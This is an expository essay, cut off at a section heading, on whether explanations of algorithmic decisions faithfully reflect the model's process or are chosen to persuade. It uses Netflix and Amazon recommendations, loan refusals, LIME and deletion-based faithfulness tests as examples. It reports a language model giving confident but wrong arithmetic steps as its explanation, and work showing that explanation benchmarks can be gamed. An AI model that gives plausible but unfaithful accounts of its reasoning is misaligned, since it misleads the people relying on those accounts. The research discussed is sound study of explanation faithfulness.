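# Faithful and persuasive explanations of algorithmic decisions, and the incentives of those who explain

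## Who explains an algorithmic decision, to whom, and for whose benefit

An explanation of an algorithmic decision is an account, given to a person, of why a computer system produced a particular result. A bank may explain why its software turned down a loan application, and a streaming service may explain why a film appears at the top of the screen by saying "We suggest this film because you watched" another one. The streaming service's explanation may be meant to inform viewers about how it chose the film, to persuade them to press play, or both. These purposes set different standards for the explanation, since a reason can encourage someone to watch a film even if the service did not use it to choose the film.

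Netflix's own account of its system shows how the reason a company displays for a recommendation can differ from the reason it made the recommendation. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) described the rows that the company labels "Because You Watched". For every title in the catalogue, one algorithm computed a ranked list of similar titles, which was the same for every member. Other algorithms then picked which of these rows a given member would see, and which titles from each. The label was a fair short account of where a row's contents came from. But Netflix also ran "evidence selection" algorithms, which chose, from everything the company could display beside a title, the few items it considered most helpful to that member. One member might see that a film had won an Oscar, another that it resembled something they had recently watched. Because separate algorithms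 chose the film and the evidence shown beside it, the Oscar, though real, may have played no part in the ranking.

### Models, and ways of explaining them

The decision in such cases comes from a model, a mathematical function that takes in a list of facts about a case and returns an output. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, write the facts as *x* and the output as *f*(*x*). For a loan, *x* might contain the applicant's income, years in the current job and the amount requested, and *f*(*x*) might be an estimated chance of default. The lender's rules then turn that number into a yes, a no or an interest rate. Engineers fit *f* to the records of past borrowers, adjusting it until its outputs match what those borrowers did, rather than writing it by hand. This fitting is called machine learning.

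People outside the lender usually cannot see *f*, partly because the lender deliberately keeps it secret. A lender that published its model would give its work to competitors, and a card company that published its fraud rules would teach fraudsters to avoid them. Even people inside the lender often cannot understand *f* because it is too complex. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that the methods that predict best, such as large collections of decision trees or deep neural networks, produce functions that no human can follow, which is why they are called "black boxes".

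Some models are simple enough to read directly, for example a short list of if-then rules. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer such models wherever they are feasible, but note that for many modern systems nobody knows how to build one. The remaining option is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate algorithm probes the model after the fact and reports something about its behaviour. Martens and colleagues remark on the irony of using a second complicated algorithm to explain the first.

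Two forms of post-hoc explanation matter most for what follows. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant 60 points out of 100 and gives one applicant 35. An attribution might assign −30 to her low income, +10 to her long job tenure and −5 to the size of the loan, which add up to the 25-point gap. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, estimates these scores with a formula from game theory. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, for example that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $200 higher. Martens and colleagues use that figure to show how much the choice of form can matter. In their example, a rejected applicant receives a list of the hundred most important features, when the only useful fact was that $200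 more in income would have changed the decision.

A table of scores still has to be turned into a sentence that a customer can use. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), a paper on tailoring explanations to their readers, describes this as the difference between explanation evidence and explanation communication. It also cites studies in which technically correct evidence, badly matched to the reader, led people to rely on a system when they should not have. Increasingly, a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, writes the sentence. A language model can put another system's decision into words. It can also answer a question itself and then, if asked, give its own account of why it answered as it did.

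### How a recommender picks a film

Recommender systems are the algorithms that select and personalise content on shopping sites, news apps, social media and streaming services. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that most of them work by finding patterns across users, on the principle that people who liked this also liked that. This approach is called collaborative filtering, and *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) describes its two classic versions. The user-based version finds members whose past ratings resemble the viewer's and suggests films they enjoyed. The natural explanation is that people with similar tastes rated the film highly. The item-based version compares films with each other, and its natural explanation is that the film is similar to one the viewer gave five stars.

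Films can be "similar" in two senses. Collaborative filtering, as Quartz explains, does not require information about a title's genre, cast or plot. It treats two films as similar because the same accounts watched both. Content-based recommendation suggests titles that share traits such as genre and cast with what the viewer already likes. Either method can produce the label "because you watched", so a viewer cannot tell from the label whether the films themselves have anything in common.

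Large services combine these methods. Netflix says it currently uses the member's own viewing and ratings, members with similar tastes, and information about the titles, along with the time of day, preferred languages and the device in use. The mathematics has also become harder to explain in a sentence. In matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about a decade ago, the system learns a short list of numbers for each viewer and each film from past behaviour. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the viewer's predicted interest in the film. The numbers have no labels such as "likes heist films", though people sometimes find one that fits. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Netflix has since adopted newer methods. Any single reason given for a recommendation is therefore a simplification, and somebody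 has to decide how to simplify.

### Eight purposes, and who gains from each

Adrian Weller's *Challenges for Transparency* (2017) sorts the reasons people want explanations of algorithms into eight purposes. It distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who owns and releases it, and from the user, typically a member of the public. Regulators and other experts become involved when someone has to check the system.

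Four of the purposes concern the system as a whole. Developers want to see what is working badly and fix it. Users want to understand the system well enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances, and to trust it. Society has to get used to the technology's strengths and limits, and safety testers need something to monitor. Two more purposes concern single decisions. Someone refused credit or sentenced with the help of software needs to check that the system worked properly and to challenge the result if it did not. An expert, perhaps a regulator, needs to trace a decision step by step after something like a driverless-car crash, to assign responsibility correctly. Weller judges all six broadly good for society, provided the explanations are faithful, which means roughly that they are accurate and hide nothing important.

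The remaining two purposes benefit the deployer. One is to make users feel comfortable with a decision so that they keep using the service. The other is to lead users into some action. In the paper's example, Amazon might recommend a product and attach an explanation so that the user clicks through and buys it. Here the user is the recipient of the explanation, while the deployer is its beneficiary. Weller thinks this makes the motive suspect, and adds that even a faithful explanation may be one the deployer picked from many to suit itself.

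Amazon has since built something very close to the example. Help Me Decide, which the company announced on 23 October 2025 according to the trade outlet PPC Land (2025), offers a button to shoppers who have looked at several similar products without buying any. Tapping it brings up one recommended product and an explanation of why it is a great choice. To make the recommendation, language models match the shopper's browsing and purchases against product details and customer reviews. Someone who has looked at children's cold-weather sleeping bags might see a warm four-person tent. In Amazon's announcement, a vice president promised customers "confidence in your purchase decision". The feature is a way to complete a stalled sale, though it may well also help a tired shopper, and the explanation may well be accurate.

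On explanations meant to comfort users, Weller cites an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier. When they only asked, 60% of people let them in. When they added that they were in a rush, 94% did. When they added only that they had to make copies, which is no reason to jump the queue, 93% did. A deployer could soothe users with equally empty reasons. But the favour was small and the person asking was standing there, so an applicant reading a bank's refusal may not be as easily satisfied.

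The line between the first six purposes and the last two is not sharp. Helping users trust a system by understanding it falls under the second purpose, while winning their trust through reassurance falls under the seventh, but the results can look the same to the deployer. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners what their explanations were for, allowing several answers each. Enhancing trust and understanding patterns in data were each named by 58.8%, debugging by 52.9%, and compliance with regulations by 8.8%. The sample is small, and the figures don't show whether those who wanted trust wanted it only where the system deserved it.

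In research on recommender systems, persuasion is an ordinary design goal. *Explainable Recommendation* lists it among seven benefits of explanations, along with transparency and effectiveness. A later survey, *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), defines persuasiveness as whether explanations make users more likely to interact with an item. The survey says that persuasiveness generally serves sellers and content creators, and that an explanation can score well on persuasiveness without honestly reflecting the model.

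### An engineer, a loan applicant and a viewer

An explanation most directly benefits the person who receives it when that person is an engineer debugging a system. Weller illustrates this use with an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies in its test pictures. A post-hoc method marks the region of each picture that most influenced the answer, and that region turns out to be snow. The classifier has learned to recognise the background, so it will probably fail on a husky in winter. Finding this flaw helps the developer, her employer and the eventual users, whereas a reassuring explanation would harm her by hiding it.

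This was also the most common use when Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Explanations went mostly to machine-learning engineers and rarely to the people affected by the decisions. Organisations held back partly because the explanations often clashed with what their own experts believed, and partly because they feared leaking private data. But an explanation can be inaccurate even when the people giving and receiving it share the same interests. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

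With a refused loan, more people are involved and they want different things. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide the roles more finely than Weller does. The lender's front-line staff operate the system, senior staff set the rules for turning its output into a decision, earlier borrowers supplied the data, and a regulator may examine the whole process. The applicant doesn't use the system but is affected by the result. She wants to know how to challenge the decision or how to get a better one next time. The lender has reason to be wary of telling her, since an applicant who understands the scoring can game it. Her question is also easy to get wrong. Martens and colleagues insist that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, because a model can predict well from stand-ins that have no causal bearing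 on whether she would repay. The reasons for her score may therefore tell her little about her finances, and sound financial advice may not address them.

The GDPR, the European data-protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Experts differ on how far the bank's interests may shape that information. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an interview and questionnaire study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, one participant thought the explanation should balance the bank's interests with the client's. Another saw conflicts "in many dimensions", though a slight majority leaned towards seeing none. The regulator also receives an explanation, and needs a different one. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches counterfactuals to the people a decision affects, who have little technical knowledge, and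 gradient-based attributions to developers and auditors. A lender can thus produce several explanations of one refusal, and the applicant will normally see only the one meant for her.

A viewer choosing a film has less at stake, and Netflix's interest is easier to measure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, and that the risk of losing the member then rose substantially. They estimated that the recommender influenced about 80% of viewing hours. More recently, Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices of two million American members and used it to simulate simpler recommenders. They found that going back to matrix factorisation would cut engagement by 4%, recommending whatever is popular by 12%, and recommending at random by 16%. These figures measure the value of the recommendations, but not the effect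 of the explanations shown beside them.

The results suggest that Netflix and the viewer often want the same thing. The researchers compared how likely a targeted viewer was to watch a title with how likely an average viewer was to watch it unprompted. Simply showing someone the title explained 6.8% of the difference. The rest came from finding people who were already inclined to watch it or who responded unusually strongly to the suggestion. But engagement measures whether people watch, and they sometimes sit through films they wish they had skipped. A reason chosen to help viewers judge a film will sometimes put them off, and Netflix would not want to display such a reason if its aim were to get the film played.

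## What makes an explanation faithful

Judging whether a stated reason is faithful requires deciding what it must match and how much it may leave out. Weller likens the standard to the oath that witnesses take in some courts, to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Suppose a lender's model refused an applicant mainly because of a missed payment and partly because of her low income. A letter blaming her short job tenure, which the model ignored, would fail this standard because it is false. One that blamed only her low income would also fail, because it omits the missed payment. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers assess explanations, describes measures for both kinds of error. Some penalise false negatives, which are important inputs that an explanation misses, and others penalise false positives, which are unimportant inputs that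 it presents as important.

Under Weller's definition, a faithful explanation can hide details that aren't important, and which details are important depends on the question. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heat maps of one photograph of a dog. One marks the regions that supported the label "Siberian husky" and the other those that supported "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each may correctly mark the regions the network used, but neither shows how it used them. The maps might be enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether the network used the background, but someone asking why it answered "husky" would learn almost nothing from them. Weller accepts that this notion of faithfulness is hard to define precisely, and recommends working out tests for one setting at a time.

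### Accuracy by degrees

Most technical work uses a definition that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out for language-processing programs in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, together with some reasons, and believes that the reasons show how the model reached its forecast. Plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst case here, because unconvincing false ones would at least put the judge on guard.

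This definition counts any mismatch with the process as a failure, even one that helps the user. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, so they do better at their task. The explanation is effective, meaning that it helps its recipient judge the answer correctly, but it is not faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

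Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn and ask for ways to show that a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

Rudin starts from the same premise but goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions such as bail should use a model that people can read instead of a complex one. If a simplified model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the recipient can't tell whether hers is among them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. For example, researchers once treated attention weights, numbers inside a language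 model that indicate which words it draws on, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. The warning applies less to a lender that decides by a short list of rules, because those rules are the decision process.

### Matching the model nearby

Nobody can directly observe a large model's decision process, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. One proxy is fidelity, which compares outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes it from accuracy. A loan model is accurate if its forecasts match what borrowers later did. A simpler model used to explain it has high fidelity if its forecasts match the loan model's, even if those are wrong.

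Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a widely known explanation method, LIME, on this idea. LIME does not try to imitate the complex model everywhere. It looks for a simple model that imitates it in the neighbourhood of one case:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* ∈ *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *x* is the case to explain, for example one email, and *f* is the complex model. *G* is a family of models that people can read, such as weighted sums of a few inputs, and *g* is any one of them. The loss *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*. The weighting πₓ defines "near" by giving each altered version of *x* a weight that shrinks as the version grows less like the original. Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is, for instance by counting the inputs it gives any weight. "Argmin" picks the *g* that minimizes the total in brackets, and this *g*,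 written ξ(*x*), is the explanation that the reader sees.

To calculate the loss, LIME first rewrites the email as a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present. It then makes many altered copies by removing words at random, runs *f* on each copy, and computes

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *z* is an altered email, *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all the copies. Each term is the squared gap between the two models' outputs, and it counts for more when the copy is close to the original. Suppose *f* gives a 90% chance that an email is about atheism, drops to 30% whenever the word "Posting" is missing, and barely moves when other words go. The *g* with the smallest loss will then give "Posting" a large weight.

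Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases the method cannot handle. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason, because the tint is in every patch. And if *f* varies very irregularly even close to *x*, no weighted sum will approximate it well there.

Even an explanation with zero loss may misidentify the rule a model uses. Suppose a lender's model looks only at income, and in the cases examined, all the high earners own homes and nobody else does. A rule based on home ownership reproduces every output, so its loss is as low as that of a rule based on income, and the loss can't be used to tell which rule the model follows.

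Rudin thinks the dispute over COMPAS is of this kind. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of inputs, to COMPAS scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may well ignore race altogether. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data. If COMPAS uses them in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, including race can improve the fit of ProPublica's model even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

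LIME reduces this danger because it switches inputs on and off separately, which would produce some examples of high earners without homes. But the model's training data may have included no such cases, and its output on them may reveal little about how it treats real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when the input is altered, and if training prepared the model for that kind of alteration.

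Even an attribution that meets both conditions matches only the model's outputs. One program may find 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by multiplying and another by looking up 120 in a table, and comparing their answers won't distinguish them. They are a counterexample to what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Fidelity shows that the reasoning matches only if that assumption holds. The difference may not matter much to a loan applicant, who mostly wants to know which facts about her changed the result, but it matters more to an engineer who has to predict how the system will behave on inputs that nobody has compared.

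### Helping an observer predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The paper treats a language model's own account of its answer as a small, readable model of a large, unreadable one, much as LIME's *g* is for *f*. An explanation fails if the observer predicts no better with it than without it, so "We considered your application carefully" fails even if it is true. "Your income was below $40,000" passes if similar applicants earning just above that amount get their loans.

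This is close to what many recipients want from an explanation, but it shares some of fidelity's weakness. If a lender favours high earners, an observer who believes it favours homeowners will still predict its decisions well as long as the two groups are the same people. The result also depends on the observer. A complete printout of a neural network's arithmetic describes the process accurately, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the network's decisions by hand.

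*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It traces the conflict to what a reader takes the explanation to mean. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. "Approved because of your high income" is correct if it means that the income was enough, but wrong if it means that the approval depended on the income, because the applicant would have been approved with the guarantor alone.

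On their view, then, the measures all require accuracy about the model, but this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation asserts and which alternatives it concerns. The official commentary on American refusal letters leaves some of this open. Its examples allow a lender to select the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below either those who just passed or all applicants. An income may look low compared with one group and ordinary compared with the other, so two honest lenders could give the same applicant different reasons.

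### Describing the model or suiting the reader

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, considered what happens when explanations are judged by people's reactions, and separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. As Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) summarise the distinction in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, a descriptive explanation reports the underlying model as faithfully as possible, for transparency, while a persuasive explanation suits how people think and what they prefer, to build trust and understanding. An explanation can be persuasive in this sense even if no one is trying to sell anything.

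Even well-meant simplification reduces fidelity. Suppose a decision tree with up to forty questions closely reproduces a lender's model. Few applicants will follow forty questions, so the explainer cuts the tree to ten. The shorter tree is wrong about every applicant whose result depended on a later question. The term Ω(*g*) in LIME's formula also trades fidelity for simplicity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of words in an explanation, which rules out a better imitation of *f* that needs even one word more. As a partial remedy, they proposed estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the estimate to the user.

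Herman worried in particular that readers' preferences would enter explanations unnoticed. If developers adjust explanations until test readers do well with them or like them, they may build the readers' biases into what is supposed to describe the model. Herman suggested keeping the study of how people think separate from the explanation itself, so that developers stay in control of how much accuracy they give up. Herman withdrew the paper in 2019, unhappy with how it presented the ideas, but other researchers still use the distinction, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite it when they separate faithful from plausible explanations.

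### True of the film, false of the recommendation

A factual explanation of a recommendation is easily confused with a faithful one, because a true statement about a film sounds like a reason for recommending it. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, require an explanation to be both, and call the combination broad truthfulness. In one of their invented examples, a service recommends *The Bourne Identity* because it is an action film with a spy hero, which suits the viewer's taste for James Bond and *Mission: Impossible*. This explanation is factual but unfaithful, because the service used collaborative filtering, which works from what other people liked. In the other example, a content-based system recommends the film to someone who liked *Casino Royale*, "because it is also in Paris". This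 kind of reason fits the algorithm, which compares the traits of films, but *Casino Royale* does not take place in Paris.

For the first case, Maes and colleagues offer a corrected explanation, that people who liked spy action films such as James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* also liked this one. This is much better, though a strict reader could still object that it adds the genre, which the algorithm did not need. Maes and colleagues also note that a service might deliberately present one kind of algorithm as another to make its system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy.

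One account divides faithfulness into transparency, which gives insight into the mechanism, and sincerity, which keeps the explanation consistent with what the system recommends. In everyday speech, sincerity concerns what the speaker believes, so it does little to guarantee faithfulness. A bank clerk who reads out a mistaken attribution in good faith is sincere, but the customer still receives an unfaithful explanation.

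Maes and colleagues do not require a faithful explanation to be complete, so it may leave out what is not essential. Rudin shows that an explanation capturing everything the model computes would be the model itself.

Martens and colleagues pointed out, in the case of refused loans, that explaining a model is different from explaining the world. This difference also matters in science. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation describes what a model computes, while only the empirical record can show whether the model matches the world.

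### A right answer by a bad route

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

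An explanation that names "Posting" is more faithful than one that names "God" or "church", even though it looks absurd. It is also effective, because the engineer learns from it not to trust the classifier on messages from anywhere else. One could fault it only by comparing it with the reasons a person would give, and Weller rejects that kind of comparison, as do Jacovi and Goldberg.

A model that relies on the wrong information is more dangerous when its explanation hides this. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels as its reasons. The doctor finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. The explanation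 fails the standard of accuracy to the process because it misstates what the model used, but it fails the predictive standard only if someone thinks to change the appointment and compare the results.

### A true account of one step

The definitions differ more sharply when the model makes only part of the decision. For example, a shop's model might score products by how well they suit each customer. Sellers then bid for position, and the shop ranks products by score multiplied by bid. A customer sees a tent in first place with the line "recommended because you looked at sleeping bags". The line may describe the scoring model perfectly, but the tent would have come tenth without the seller's bid.

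If the line only has to match the scoring model, it satisfies both Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and the fidelity standard. It breaks Weller's oath because the shop has left out the payment, which is an important detail. Whether it meets the predictive definition depends on whether the "related inputs" include a lower bid. Maes and colleagues similarly warn that explanations of single recommendations can omit crucial facts about how the wider system works, and that they should not imply more than they cover.

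Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis of loan refusals to the model and its cut-off score, leaving aside any human intervention. That is sensible for studying a measure, but a customer who wonders why she was shown a tent is asking about the shop's whole procedure. For her question, *f* has to stand for the scores and the bids together, and the line about sleeping bags then fails the other definitions too.

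### Accurate but misunderstood

An explanation can also describe a process exactly and leave its reader with a false belief. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found this fault in a type of program that researchers had accepted as faithful by design. In such a program, a selector highlights some words in a text, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. The highlights are therefore a correct record of all of the predictor's input.

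Readers, however, attribute intentions to what they see, which Jacovi and Goldberg call social attribution. They may assume that the selector summarised the text fairly and left the decision to the predictor, when the selector may already have determined the result. In one invented example, a film review calls a history of Iran interesting and says the writer was only disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative. It has also learned to imitate the highlights that people choose, and people avoid giving a country as a reason, so it passes on "disappointed" and the predictor answers "negative". A reader would think the program had made an innocent mistake about that word, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the result.

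A selector could even signal its answer through the positions of the highlights, for instance by marking the start of the text for one answer and the end for the other. To see whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to guess the decisions from the positions alone. On a set of film reviews where random guessing would score 50%, it scored 69% for one highlighting method and 54% for another. This shows that the positions carried information about the answer, though they acknowledge that it does not prove the predictors used the positions.

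They remedy this by reversing the order. The predictor decides from the whole text, and the selector then finds words that alone would lead the same predictor to the same decision. This design guarantees that the words are supporting evidence, so the program can present them as such. Weller's definition covers misunderstandings of this kind because it requires an explanation to convey a true understanding, whereas a definition that only compares the explanation with the process does not cover them.

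### What a student needs

Agarwal and colleagues argue that some uses call for plausibility more than faithfulness. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis needs the model's real reasons, but a student who asks a language model for the value of five factorial does not. The model may have memorised the answer, and telling the student so would teach her nothing. She learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model did no multiplication. Kunz and Kuhlmann give a similar example from ordinary teaching, in which someone might explain 12 ÷ 4 as sharing twelve slices of pizza among four people, though they probably did not reach the answer that way.

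But the multiplication helps the student because it is correct, and a plausible explanation can be incorrect. Kunz and Kuhlmann asked a language model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54. It answered 0.8117 and, when they asked why, gave orderly steps in which the two fractions added up to 0.7117. The fractions add up to about 0.2017, and the right total is about 0.7417. Kunz and Kuhlmann stress that factual correctness is crucial for learners, who can't be expected to spot such errors. The classroom case therefore supports factual explanations better than plausible ones.

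Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. They regard it as something the explainer wants, not a merit of the explanation. People who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, and once they do, they can judge for themselves whether it convinces them. An explainer that sets out to convince them will also try when the decision is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues' example holds up against this objection if the student is asking about arithmetic. The multiplication correctly answers "how do I work out 5!", whatever the model did. But it may be false as an answer to "how did you work it out", which a student would have good reason to ask when deciding whether to trust the same model with harder sums.

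## Testing faithfulness when the model can be examined

The simplest check on an explanation, asking people whether it looks right, measures plausibility, because they can only compare the explanation with the reasons they would have had themselves. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network trained to find cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time on its images. Because far more of the centre's patients have cancer, the network can do well by detecting the stamp. If it relies on the stamp, a radiologist who approves a heat map that marks a tumour and rejects one that marks the stamp will be wrong both times.

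A map's tidy appearance is no better guide to its faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues mention SmoothGrad, a method whose developers presented it as an improvement because its maps were less speckled than those from older methods, although it isn't clear that a faithful map should be smooth.

Researchers therefore change the model or its inputs and compare what happens with what the explanation implies.

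### Removing the stated reasons

If a model refused an applicant because of her postcode, a different postcode should make refusal less likely. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for language-processing programs, built two measures on this idea. Write *m*(*x*) for the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when it has the full input *x*, and *r* for the inputs that the explanation names. Then

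comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons should weaken the model's answer. Despite the name, it should score low on sufficiency, because the real reasons alone should support the answer almost as well as the full input does.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 0.90 chance of refusal. One explanation is her debt ratio (the share of her income that goes on debts), and another is her postcode. A tester neutralises a number in the application by replacing it with an ordinary value, such as the average, because she can't delete it as she would a word from a sentence.

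| Reason named | Chance of refusal with it neutralised | Chance of refusal with only it kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Postcode | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The debt ratio scores badly on both measures. Neutralising it lowers the chance of refusal by only 0.05, and keeping only the debt ratio lowers it by 0.55. Neutralising the postcode lowers the chance by 0.50, and keeping only the postcode lowers it by just 0.10. The applicant would probably find the debt ratio the more convincing reason, but the model hardly used it.

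Removing any words may disrupt a language model's predictions, so a score needs a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues used randomly chosen words. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in each text, in order of their attribution scores, and averaged the drops. In a set of film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. Attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.129 on the reviews, but only 0.037 on a set of factual claims to be verified, barely better than the 0.034 for random words.

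DeYoung and colleagues also compared the explanations with passages that people had marked as evidence for each verdict. On the film reviews, attention weights matched these passages better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Attention weights thus looked more sensible by human standards, but they did worse than LIME on both deletion measures.

Similar tests exist for recommender systems. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* describes a "probability of necessity", the share of explained recommendations that drop off the list when the system ignores the features named in the explanation. It also describes a "probability of sufficiency", the share that stay on the list when the system uses only those features.

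Deletion gives the wrong answer when either of two reasons would have been enough on its own. For the applicant who had both a high income and a guarantor, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero, though together they account for the whole decision. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tester who removes inputs one after another will wrongly conclude that the first of the two she removed was useless.

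### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

A more general objection, which also applies to LIME, is that deletion produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, such as a review with a tenth of its words missing or a photograph with grey holes in it. When the model's confidence falls, the tester can't tell whether the drop comes from removing the reason for the prediction or just from the unusual input.

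Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of replacement pixels matters for images. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs by replacing pixels, starting with those each method ranked most important, and recording how fast the network's answer weakened. They repeated the test with different replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled neighbouring pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a replacement that suits it.

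They proved that the best explanation also depends on the test when the model is a plain weighted sum, even though everyone knows exactly how such a model works. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's weight times its value, so the best-scoring explanation ranks inputs by that product. Adding random noise to an input changes the output by the weight times the noise, so the best-scoring explanation ranks inputs by weight alone.

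Running the test backwards, starting from a blank image and restoring the most important pixels first, gave a steadier ranking. But Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the score then came from images very unlike real photographs, so the steadiness is not reassuring. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed that anyone who controls a model can exploit such unusual inputs. They raised one comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions or explanations for ordinary film reviews.

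One reply is to remove the named inputs from the training data too and retrain the model, so that texts with gaps resemble those it was trained on. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. It may also rely on another input that predicts equally well, and Zhou and colleagues note that the tester will then wrongly dismiss the original reason. Another reply is to train the original model on texts with random gaps, which avoids the need for a second model but has to be planned before the original is built.

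For each network, Picard and colleagues constructed an image that produces no activity in the last layer before the output, and replaced pixels with pieces of it. This filler was a better compromise than the usual ones between erasing information and keeping the picture similar to those the network was trained on.

The objection is weaker for loans, since an average debt ratio is common on applications. But neutralising one input at a time can still produce an unrealistic applicant, such as a nineteen-year-old with fifteen years of credit history.

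### Scrambling the model

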